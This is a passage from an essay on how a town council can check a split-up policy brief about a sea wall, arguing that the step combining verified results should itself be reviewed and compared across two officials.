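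All this would take months, so the council should save it for large decisions that are hard to reverse. For a new bus shelter, it might check only the price and the location. If a storm forces a quick decision on the sea wall, the officials can skip some steps, but they should list the skipped steps so that councillors know what nobody has checked.

### Does splitting the brief hide the judgement?

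The strongest objection to this procedure is that every part can pass its check, yet the decision still depends on how somebody combines them. For example, suppose reviewers have confirmed all of the council's earlier cost figures for slow, moderate and fast sea-level rise. One official thinks a fast rise is unlikely, compares average costs and recommends the higher wall. Another wants to avoid the worst regret and recommends staged retreat.

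Both officials used the same verified costs and reached opposite conclusions. A long list of completed checks could even mislead councillors into thinking that the choice followed from the evidence alone. Splitting the brief can also hide links between its parts, such as their reliance on the same gauge.

Pozniak and Sania acknowledge a related worry, that benchmarks may oversimplify contested political judgement. They agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would not be useful, and reply that they propose only limited tasks within work that people supervise. This reply is incomplete because none of their five example tasks is the combining step, which produces the recommendation. A ministry could test models on all five and never examine that step.

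A better reply is to make the combining a task too, with its own card, log entry and named person responsible. The Government Analysis Function similarly recommends that, for large models that several groups use, reviewers check both the separate modules and how they fit together. In the town, the assurer could use a dependency diagram, like those in engineers' safety cases, to find estimates that rely on the same data.

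The council could also ask a second official to combine the same checked results without seeing the head of planning's summary. If one official recommends the wall and the other staged retreat, the difference must come from how they combined the results, because both started from the same ones. Councillors can then ask each official to explain their reasoning. Two complete briefs that disagreed would be much harder to compare, since they might differ in data, methods and values all at once.

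This won't expose everything. The two officials may share professional habits, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. Some judgements are also hard to write down as a rule. A councillor who has lived in the town for forty years may weigh the loss of a seafront street against everything else without being able to say how much each thing counted. Voters elect councillors to make judgements like that, and can remove them for making bad ones. If an official or an AI adviser makes the same judgement and hides it behind the words "on balance", voters may never learn that anyone made it.
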